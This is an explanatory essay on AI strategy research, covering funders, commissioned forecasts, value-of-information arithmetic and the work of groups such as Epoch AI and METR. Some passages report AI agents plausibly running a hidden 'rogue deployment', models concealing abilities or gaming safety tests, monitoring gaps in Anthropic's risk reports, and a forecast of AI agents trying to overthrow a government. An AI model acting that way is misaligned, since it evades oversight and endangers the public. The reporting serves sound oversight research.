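# Research for AI Strategy Decisions: Who Could Use It, How It Is Commissioned, and Who Advises

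## What AI strategy research is and who does it

AI strategy research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and affect the world, done to help someone decide what to do about it. It may help a foundation choose what to fund, an AI company choose when to release a system, or a government weigh a law. The work produced ranges from long reports to single probability estimates. The researchers come from philosophy, economics, statistics and computer science, and many work at small nonprofits rather than in university departments.

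AI strategy researchers often ask when AI of a given ability will exist. They call estimates of this AI timelines, and often have in mind "transformative AI", which Epoch, a research organisation launched in 2022, described as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They also ask how fast AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it (the takeoff speed), and how dangerous these developments will be.

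Katja Grace's *Why work at AI Impacts?* (2022) describes how plans should depend on when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will take off. If it is five years away, it makes sense to work out what particular companies and officials should do in conditions much like today's, and to go and talk to them. If it is twenty years away, there is time for slow basic research on making AI do what people intend, and for building relationships with institutions, since the individuals will have moved on. If it is a hundred years away, it may be better to improve society's general ability to respond to new technologies. A takeoff lasting weeks calls for contingency plans that somebody can carry out at once, while one lasting decades leaves time for regulation and for engineers to build systems, watch them fail and fix them. Grace also thinks it would be useful to find that the risk of human extinction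 is insubstantial, because that would free a great deal of effort for more valuable work.

By 2026 researchers were asking narrower versions of these questions, with checkable answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened in April 2026 and asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) gave the same odds by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. This milestone is some way short of transformative AI, so anyone using it to plan for transformative AI also has to explain how the two are connected.

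METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the dangers posed by the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so its conclusion would soon be out of date, as is common in this field.

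### Understanding and intervening

Grace sorts work on AI risk into two broad kinds. The first is interventions, which try to change what happens and include both technical safety research and policy work. The second is "understanding the situation", which means finding out what will happen with AI, and what it will do to society, under different interventions.

Grace thinks people who intervene also learn a good deal, but mostly about how to reach their own goal. Someone who tries to get AI companies to collaborate will learn how people at those companies get on, how they make decisions and how to run an event, but very little about whether collaboration would make the future go better. She allows for exceptions, and gives the example of the theory of mesa-optimisation, the idea that training may produce a system that itself pursues goals. The theory came from an organisation mainly concerned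 with intervening, and the whole field learned from it something about what AI systems might be like.

She had a reason for using the clumsy phrase. Most people call this activity "AI strategy", but she thought of strategy as deciding what to do, which resembles engineering. Working out what the world is like comes first, and is more like science. People who think of themselves as strategists tend to hurry past that stage. They ask how bad it would be for the other side to win an AI arms race before they have established that there is an arms race, that countries are the right units to think about, or that a government that gets the technology first would end up putting its own values into practice. She wasn't satisfied with "AI forecasting" either, because it suggests little more than putting dates on milestones, but she admitted that she had no better word.

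The warning is a good one, though the science is hard to separate from the strategy. AI Impacts, the group that Grace co-founded, arranges its questions as trees, with the decisions they might inform at the root. One question near the root is how likely AI progress is to jump suddenly at around human level. That leads to whether sudden jumps are common in the history of technology, and then to whether penicillin caused one in the figures for syphilis. A historian of medicine could study the last question for its own sake. Here it is part of AI strategy research because it helps answer the questions closer to the root, and the whole tree is usually called by that name.

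### Funders, grantees, contractors, advisers and reviewers

An invented project illustrates the roles in this research. The *funder* is a foundation with $50 million to spend on AI safety. It could endow doctoral programmes, which would take ten years to produce results, or hire people who can start advising governments next month. The choice depends largely on whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, so the foundation wants to know how likely that is.

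An institute that is already building a model of AI progress applies for support, and the foundation gives it $500,000. The institute is a *grantee*, because it chose the question and may publish an answer that the foundation dislikes. The foundation also pays a forecasting company $60,000 to answer twelve of the foundation's own questions by 1 March. That company is a *contractor*, and its work is commissioned research, because the party that pays set the question. An economist who has lunch with the foundation's director every month and tells her how he would spend the money is an *adviser*. A computer scientist who reads the institute's draft and points out that it counts the same chips twice is a *reviewer*.

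People often confuse advisers with reviewers. An adviser considers the decision, while a reviewer considers only the report. A reviewer can find a report sound, think the grant based on it is foolish, and never be asked about the grant.

Each role has its own risks. A grantee who wants another grant has a motive to reach the conclusions the funder hopes for. A contractor may answer the assigned question when a different one mattered more. Advice given over lunch leaves no record, so an outsider can't tell what the adviser said or whether he was right. It therefore helps to know who chose the question for any piece of research and who paid for the work.

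### The organisations

Much of the money for this work has come from Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it served mainly as the staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion. It had also directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and twice that in most of 2025. Its programmes are now funds that outside donors can join, although it closed one of them, the Forecasting Fund, in March 2026.

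Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives two reasons for dropping the name Open Philanthropy: outsiders confused the organisation with Good Ventures, and the word "open" no longer fit as well. When the founders chose that word in 2014, staff published notes of nearly every conversation they had with an expert. They stopped doing this as the organisation grew, so the public record of who told the funder what is thinner for later years, which affects anyone who studies how research influences grants.

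The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the oldest of the research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including questions about AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

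GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an offshoot of the Oxford institute and is now far bigger than most of its peers. It grew out of a group at Yale, spent three years inside the institute and left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it ended that year with 40 full-time staff and had spent $11.9 million, nearly double its 2024 spending. It publishes research, trains newcomers and gives advice. Its staff gave AI companies comments on their safety policies, and one of them was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed its 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism and made their own forecasts for comparison with the author's.

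AI Impacts has shrunk. It answers questions about the future of AI on a public website, for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers, and is best known for its surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes one that gathered predictions from 2,778 AI researchers. AI Impacts had two full-time people in early 2022 and had once had seven for a summer. In late November 2026 it listed one researcher, Grace, and gave its base as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The newest post on its blog at that time was from October 2025.

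Two of the organisations specialise in forecasts. Metaculus runs a website where anyone can estimate the probability of future events, and it combines the estimates into one forecast. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. In 2026 it was also selling workshops, private copies of its platform, and the services of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their past accuracy. One customer, Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of the budgets of two American research agencies, which made Metaculus a contractor like the one in the invented example.

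The Forecasting Research Institute mainly studies how to improve forecasts, though it also makes them. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. The institute's *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk. It also describes conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a given policy.

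Epoch AI and METR mostly do measurement work. Epoch AI, which launched as Epoch, began in 2021 with volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now keeps databases of chips, data centres and the computing power used to train AI, and it tests new models. It is also the clearest case of one organisation in two roles, since it receives grants and works for paying clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants of about $47.8 million from Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 95% of the total for donations listed with an amount. The same page also lists paying clients, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office and a division of the investment firm Bridgewater.

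When Epoch AI considers a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It prefers work that it can make public, and it makes no policy recommendations. These rules have not always been enough to maintain confidence in its work. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's best-known product, a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and had access to the problems when other AI companies did not. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director conceded that this had lowered confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI had also disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked, which the director called a mistake and promised not to repeat.

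METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations from a fairly wide group, including the Audacious Project (an initiative housed at TED), several foundations and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models and could hardly do its work without their cooperation. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR also often reviews AI companies' own reports on risk and publishes its assessments.

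### What it means to use research

All of these organisations want decision-makers to use their work, but "use" can mean several things. Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) identifies seven meanings. Writers on the subject now commonly distinguish three, and the invented foundation can illustrate each.

Research use is *instrumental* when the research settles a particular decision. For example, the forecasting company reports a 70% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, so the foundation drops the doctoral programmes. Use is *conceptual* when research changes how people think. The foundation's staff might read the institute's report and make no decision because of it, but start asking whether each proposal will pay off in time. Use is *symbolic* when someone cites research to support a choice they have already made. For example, the director promises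 the money to the government advisers in January, then cites the 70% forecast to her board in March.

Researchers who hope for influence usually picture direct, or instrumental, use of their work. Weiss thought such use was the exception. She argued in a 1977 article, which Conaway recommends to people in education policy, that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find solutions. Conaway also thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than the direct use that people assume is normal.

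This makes influence hard to trace. Conceptual use may leave no citation, because the staff who absorbed the idea no longer remember where they got it. Symbolic use leaves a clear citation, but from outside it looks just like instrumental use, since the foundation quotes the same report and makes the same grant in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what the foundation meant to do before anyone read the report, and few foundations write that down.

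## When finding out more is worth paying for

A foundation that writes down what it would do without a piece of research can also estimate what the research is worth to it. If no likely finding would change its plans, it usually shouldn't pay for the research. Grace thinks findings about AI would change a great deal, and she argued in her 2022 essay that people worried about AI should put more of their effort into getting them.

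She wrote it while recruiting for AI Impacts. She said that understanding the situation might be only almost as good as intervening, and she went back and forth on this. She accepts that the field needs both, but she claims that the next person to join, if they have general skills, would do more good by improving everyone's understanding of the situation than by joining the best intervention she knows of.

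### Grace's argument

Grace starts from how little people in the field understand. They disagree about the basic scenario they expect, and their explanations of why humanity would die out vary from person to person and change over the years. They are generally pleased when someone offers to clarify things. Some of their assumptions also look wrong when checked. Many assumed that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on any natural scale of intelligence, so AI would pass from one level to the other almost at once. As far as she can tell, the two probably aren't close on objective measures. Impressive new technologies also don't usually cause large jumps in any particular measure.

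Not knowing matters here only if the answers would change what people do. Her clearest example is timing, because her plans for five, twenty and a hundred years have little in common. Her twenty-year plan includes building a movement around AI. With a hundred years, she would turn to the dangers of weaker AI and other nearer technologies. She suggests building the movement around technological risk in general in that case, because people who had rallied around AI alone might lose heart long before the century ended.

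The answers to other questions would also change what people should do. If AI could become superhuman before anyone noticed, safety researchers would need a complete, proven solution in advance, even if they had little chance of finding one, and everyone else would need to agree not to start the process. If the change took years, researchers could rely on some trial and error. If AI posed no substantial risk of extinction, people could even help AI become superhuman.

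Few people were looking for these answers. Grace guessed that between ten and a hundred times as much labour went into intervening as into understanding, though she hadn't measured it carefully. She suspected that others overestimated the research effort because they heard so much talk about these questions at parties and on blogs. Some people asked her whether there was any research left to do, but AI Impacts had about a hundred projects written down. She also compared the field with climate science, where many researchers have worked for decades on an arguably easier problem. Her estimate is now more than four years old, and GovAI and Epoch AI have grown a good deal since, so it is a poor guide to how neglected the work is today.

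Finally, she thinks one person's findings can redirect far more than one person's effort, because influential people were already asking for help in assessing the situation. Much of her argument depends on this premise, but redirecting effort gains only the difference in value between the old work and the new. Suppose a year of research has a one in twenty chance of moving 100 person-years of work to something 20% more valuable. The move would gain the equivalent of 20 person-years, so the expected gain is one person-year, which the researcher could have contributed by joining an intervention. Better odds or a bigger improvement would favour research, but Grace gives no figure for either. She says only that the chance seems high enough, intuitively, to make research a good prospect.

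### What a study is worth

For a single decision, a funder can calculate the *value of information*, which is the expected result of the best choice with the research minus the expected result of the best choice without it. An expected result is the average of the possible results, weighted by their likelihood.

The invented foundation has $50 million to spend and thinks there is a 40% chance that timelines are short, meaning that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030. Project A would hire people who can start advising governments next month, and project B would endow doctoral programmes. The foundation scores each project on the good it would do, and values one point at $10 million.

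| | Timelines short (40%) | Timelines long (60%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A: government advisers | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Project B: doctoral programmes | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

Without research, the foundation picks A, with an expected score of 5.8 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3). If it could first learn whether timelines are short or long, it would pick A if they are short and B if they are long, raising the expected score to 8.8 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8). Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3.0 points, or $30 million, which is the most that any study of timelines could be worth to this decision.

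Real researchers make mistakes. Suppose the foundation hires some who are right 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long, and imagine 100 such cases. Timelines are short in 40, and the researchers correctly predict this in 28. Timelines are long in the other 60, but the researchers wrongly predict short ones in 18. So they predict short timelines in 46 cases and are right in 28 of those, or 61%. The foundation then does best with A, which averages 7.26. In the remaining 54 cases they predict long timelines and are right in 42, and the foundation does best with B, which averages 6.67.

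The average score over all 100 cases is 6.94, so the research is worth about 1.14 points, or $11 million. That figure includes the 12 cases in which the foundation endows doctoral programmes shortly before AI takes over most AI research, and scores 2 when it could have scored 10.

Research is worth so much here because the decision is close. A is the better project whenever the chance of short timelines is above about 38%, and the foundation's initial estimate is 40%. If that estimate had been 90%, a prediction of long timelines would only lower it to 79%. The foundation would pick A whatever the research predicted, so the research would be worth nothing.

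Suppose the foundation could also fund project C, a six-month fellowship for people who could enter government at once and stay for decades. C scores 7 whether timelines are short or long, so without research the foundation would choose it. If the researchers predict long timelines, C still beats B by 7 to 6.67. If they predict short ones, A beats C, but only by 7.26 to 7. The value of the research therefore falls to about 0.12 points, or $1.2 million. More accurate research would lose a smaller share of its value.

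| How often the researchers are right | Value with only A and B | Value with C as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 2.38 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.80 |

With C available, researchers who are right 90% of the time are worth about ten times as much as those who are right 70% of the time. A foundation that can't tell them apart may do worse by consulting them. If it mistook the 70% researchers for 90% ones, it would choose B whenever they predicted long timelines. It would then average 6.94, slightly less than the 7 it could have had by ignoring them. This is a reason to pay reviewers and to track how accurate past forecasts were.

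### Good decisions without good predictions

Project C represents an objection that Holden Karnofsky made in December 2025. Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, and Grace had named him among the influential people who wanted help assessing the situation. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that bad forecasts had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants.

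Karnofsky replied that people can predict well and decide badly, or predict badly and decide well. Because prediction takes a lot of work, he often looks for the least he can do and still decide well. He gives the example of a trader, who cares a lot about whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk but puts much less work into estimating the full range of prices it might reach. He thought a 10–50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent action. His position is milder than that of critics who say forecasting has produced no benefit.

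In 2021 he gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, and by late 2025 he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He still doesn't think his grants would have been better if he had acted like the people with shorter timelines. He recalls that many of those with the shortest timelines wanted more aggressive funding of AI safety research and less effort on policy. He also remembers a common feeling that a funder should treat the amount of money it gave out as a measure of success. He believes that following this advice would have been worse in many cases, though this is his judgment of his own decisions and can't be tested.

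The arithmetic supports him only if something like C exists and is good enough. If C scored 6, the 70% researchers would still be worth 0.94 points, but at 7.3 they would be worth nothing. Somebody also has to find out that C does equally well in both futures, which is the work Grace calls understanding the situation. Karnofsky did a good deal of it himself, spending significant time on what the funder should do if it had ten years, five years or three.

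He relied on a rough forecast too. In 2016 he wrote that he would have given AI a lower priority if he had put the chance of very advanced AI within twenty years at 10% or less. So he and Grace disagree less than they first appear to. He doubts the value of a more precise date once the chance is clearly high enough to act on.

Grace had answered part of the objection in advance. She imagines walking down a dark corridor toward an unknown danger. A little light would show whether it was a dragon or a cliff, and so whether she needed a sword or ropes. She would still pay a lot for the light even if someone had worked out that the best plan was the same for both, because a person who can see will strike and dodge better throughout.

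A funder, too, makes many small choices after picking a project, such as whom to hire and which officials to meet first. If research improved C's results by 5%, it would add 0.35 points, about three times what the 70% researchers add by changing the choice of project.

Grace's reply is only partly convincing. She says herself that people who intervene learn mostly about how to reach their own goal, and small choices require that kind of knowledge. The staff of a fellowship may learn more from their first year's fellows than from any study of takeoff speed. Her reply works better for research that describes the danger in detail than for research that predicts when it will arrive. It could also justify paying for almost any research unless someone can name the small choices it would inform.

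Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also commented on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, thinks timelines matter little for technical work beyond the fact that AI "could be soon". He thinks nobody knows the date, and that arguing about it wastes time and polarises people. He doubts that Open Philanthropy's forecasts made much difference to its technical grants, because people almost always prefer to act on short timelines, where they expect more influence. The example supports his view if the difference in influence is large. If A scored 20 when timelines were short, a foundation choosing between A and B would pick A whatever the 70% researchers told it.

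Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that slow projects can also have a great deal of influence. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, helped launch the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He also remembers meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. If B's score under long timelines doubled to 16 as well, the foundation's choice would be open again, and the 70% researchers would be worth 2.7 points.

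Ord's middle estimate for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred years away. He thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, so a funder probably can't buy 90% accuracy on this question at any price. The funder still can't assume whichever date it likes, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Ord would spread effort across early and late arrival, and have governments and academics do more about early arrival, when the world will be least prepared.

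Choosing the option that is never far from the best is a different policy, and can be a mistake. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord warns against minimising regret instead of maximising impact. Suppose C scored only 5.5. It would never fall more than 4.5 points short of the best project, while A could fall 5 short, so a foundation that wanted to limit its regret would choose C, even though A would do more good on average.

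Nobody can put a figure like 70% on the chance that most studies of AI are right, and people disagree about how far a rough study should move a funder. Shah and another commenter discussed a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with biology to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. The commenter argued that people can find weak arguments for any date, so a weak argument for a particular date is hardly evidence for it. Shah thought that someone who starts with only vague impressions can reasonably change their mind a lot because of an error-prone argument, provided it has some connection to reality. Both could be right about different funders. In the example, researchers who are right 60% of the time are worth half a point to a foundation with only A and B, and nothing to one that also has C.

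### Questions that can wait

Even research that would change a decision may not be worth paying for yet. Suppose that in five years AI tools let people do a hundred times as much strategy research as they can now. A researcher who spends this year on a question nobody needs answered before then adds very little. She would do better to work on decisions that will come sooner, or on speeding up the arrival of useful tools. On this view, how to divide up distant galaxies and how to design laws for living alongside superintelligent machines can wait. It is more urgent to know which checks on political power will stop working as AI spreads through government.

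The strength of this argument depends on how likely AI is to do the work in time. Suppose a study is worth 1.14 points if nobody else will ever do it. An even chance that AI will do it in time cuts that to about 0.57, and a 90% chance cuts it to about 0.11. Halving a project's value needn't rule it out, since one project can easily be more than twice as good as another, but a tenfold cut is much harder to overcome.

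The same reasoning applies to the field as a whole. If the value of extra work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done, a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as an equally important one that can't wait. If the chance is 90%, it should get a tenth as much, which is still more than a token effort.

It is hard to be 90% sure that AI will help answer a question in time. The best tools may stay inside a company that has no interest in the question, or AI may improve faster at engineering than at philosophy. The decision may also come early, and officials may need time to get used to an idea before they act on it. But someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would think far more about space before anyone reached the moon. If AI speeds up research enormously, similar confidence may be reasonable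 for many questions.

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* separates the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that humans ought to answer for themselves, and its author worries about putting questions in either group by mistake. A little early human work can help even with the questions left to AI, because people who have tried to answer a question can better judge an AI's answer.

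Some preparations, such as building defences against engineered diseases or a coalition behind a law, also take years no matter how good the tools become. A funder needs to identify these early and have at least a rough idea of when advanced AI will arrive, because that timing determines how long everything else can wait.

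## Which funders and AI companies could use research, and for which decisions

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has decided that very little can wait, and it is rapidly increasing its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of its grantmaking in those areas, reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It expects the 2026 total to pass $1 billion, which is about as much as it directed to all its causes together in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

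The people who approve these grants have little time to read. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, wanted to set up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved a first $10 million 12 days after its first conversation with him. A six-month study can help with a decision like that only if it is already finished. Staff working at this speed need estimates they can look up, and they need to have agreed in advance what would change their plans.

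Some of the organisation's decisions are slower, such as how to divide money between projects that produce results soon and projects that take years. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and plan for both early and late arrival. Zabel's team would probably get more from a list of projects that could still matter by 2028 than from another estimate of when transformative AI will arrive.

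The head of AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, largely because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, revenue growth at AI companies and personal daily use of AI. The post giving these reasons doesn't include a forecasting report among them, though it mentions that many experts have moved in the same direction. It also describes most of the work as worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. If so, a more precise date would change few individual grants, as Karnofsky argued, though it could still change how fast to spend the money.

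Funders may also be unsure whether a project would help or do harm. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* quotes their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2020 couldn't say whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He also couldn't say whether faster AI development would be good or bad overall. The funder therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and training, which looked useful either way. Research that showed even the direction of an effect would have been very useful to the funder.

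Coefficient Giving also funds research that other people use. It is renewing its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four years. The October 2026 grant on Epoch AI's list of funders looks like the first of three yearly payments.

Karnofsky made the fullest attempt to list what a funder would like to know. In 2022 he published eleven questions that he considered important and actionable, and for each he noted how the answer could be used, how he would start answering it, and who was already working on it.

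The first question on the list is how hard alignment will be, that is, making advanced AI do what people intend. Karnofsky thought many possible actions involve a trade-off, because helping careful developers to lead may speed up the race, while promoting caution may let less careful ones take the lead. If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, funders could spend a huge amount on spreading them and getting developers to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it isn't, funders could instead help the countries, companies and people most likely to act wisely to move faster. Many people had opinions on the question, but he knew of fewer than ten who were trying to produce something that would substantially change readers' minds.

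Few questions could redirect more funding than this one, because its two answers call for nearly opposite spending. But Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to settle it within a few years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation. The grant makes sense if alignment is hard enough to need this research but not too hard for it to succeed.

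### Pooled funds and individual donors

Funders with much less money face similar choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from the public and mostly supports individuals and small projects. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds.

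Commissioning research for a single small grant rarely makes sense. If the value of research scales with the money being spent, research worth $11 million to the invented foundation, which has $50 million to spend, would be worth about $11,000 for a $50,000 grant. The foundation's forecasting contract alone cost more than $50,000.

A small fund therefore depends on research that is already public, or on studies that help with many grants. For example, a manager might have a few weeks to choose between two applicants who each want six months' salary. A short survey of which kinds of work need more people would help with this choice and many later ones. Karnofsky's notes on who was working on each question were a rough version of such a survey.

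Individual donors usually want a recommendation. Coefficient Giving typically works with people who want recommendations for at least $1 million of giving a year, and in 2024 it advised dozens of donors, recommending grants worth tens of millions of dollars (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). The donor makes the final decision, and needs the name of an organisation and some reason to trust the adviser. A forecast, such as a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2035, is little use to a donor until somebody has worked out which organisations it makes more worth funding.

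Berger also points out that these donors' money isn't interchangeable. Each donor has particular causes and limits, so a finding that would lead Good Ventures to move $20 million from one programme to another may not change how any other donor spends its money.

### New money from AI companies

The next large donors may be people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company has also made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts this contribution among the company's costly choices for safety.

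Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but does not know how large it will be or when it will come. It wants organisations to grow now so that they can spend the money well later. A year-by-year forecast of these donations would be useful to Coefficient Giving and to any charity deciding whether to sign a five-year lease.

The donors must decide when to sell their shares and whether to give now or later. Karnofsky's list also includes the question of how funders who care about the long-term future should invest. He thought they should consider holding assets that do well if AI advances quickly, because money might matter most in that case. A good case for particular investments could influence tens of billions of dollars. An extra percentage point of return each year on $10 billion would add more than $1 billion over ten years. When he wrote the list, two finance professionals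 were starting an advisory firm to look at some of these issues.

Anthropic's staff already own an extreme version of the investment he described. Their wealth will probably grow if AI advances quickly, but a collapse in AI shares could wipe out much of their giving at once. They need financial advice before they are able to sell their shares, from someone who also has a considered view of AI.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, makes decisions about grants and safety. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI, and its board has to choose the grants. Its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, sits on both the board and the committee.

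In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano, speaking for himself, explains why he thinks AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If he is right, a study due in 2028 would come too late for the committee, which needs to know what evidence should stop a release next month. The foundation's health grants can probably wait longer, although how long depends on how soon AI will change medical research.

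### Decisions inside AI companies

AI companies decide when to start training a model, whether staff may use it and when to sell it. Executives usually make these decisions, sometimes under a board or committee, and may have weeks to decide.

One question Karnofsky raised is what a company should do when it is close to transformative AI. He imagined a company that is almost certain three more months of scaling would produce an AI that can automate science. The company needs at least another year to be confident of aligning the system, and has little idea whether its rivals are close behind. It could carry on and hope, approach the other companies, or go to its government. To approach the companies or the government, it would have to know what to tell them and what to ask for.

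He expected the answers to show what companies should do years in advance, such as setting up ways to coordinate with governments or deciding when research is too dangerous to publish. When he worked through such scenarios, protecting a model from theft seemed both extremely difficult and important in most of them. He knew of no plausible general proposal for how a company should act, and he knew of at most a handful of people trying to produce one within about a year.

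Karnofsky later worked on a narrower version of the problem at Anthropic, as one of four main authors of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report estimated the risk that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, would contribute to a catastrophe, and rated it very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed this report and Anthropic's later reports.

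### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company sets out its argument as eight claims in its *Risk Report* (2026). The first is that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards that might prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

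METR published its assessment on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

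The reason for the rating is more useful than the rating itself to a company that is about to train a more capable model. If the current model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the next one may not be safe. Anthropic could respond by improving its monitoring, gathering better evidence of alignment before its next report, or holding back a model until it had done both.

The review came too late to affect the models it covered. Anthropic's assessment ran to 15 July, and METR published its review 14 weeks later. METR also had no power to stop a release. Anthropic had engaged METR and given the reviewers the internal version of its report, but they had no other evidence and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR made minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

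Closer access can add to what a review finds. METR had such access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, which covered the danger of AI taking over research and development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but this time it also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by July. This finding is easier to act on than a general rating because a company can decide in advance what it will do when it crosses a threshold.

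Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as in earlier years on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for this conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Mother Jones also reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. But METR did win the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it.

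METR has been willing to criticise. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report had a revised threshold for automated AI research, though it is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the revision.

Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 timelines report at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, even with better access. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and training may simply teach a model to do well on the available tests. It is therefore easier for a reviewer to find holes in a company's argument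 than to estimate the danger reliably.

### What a six-week delay achieves

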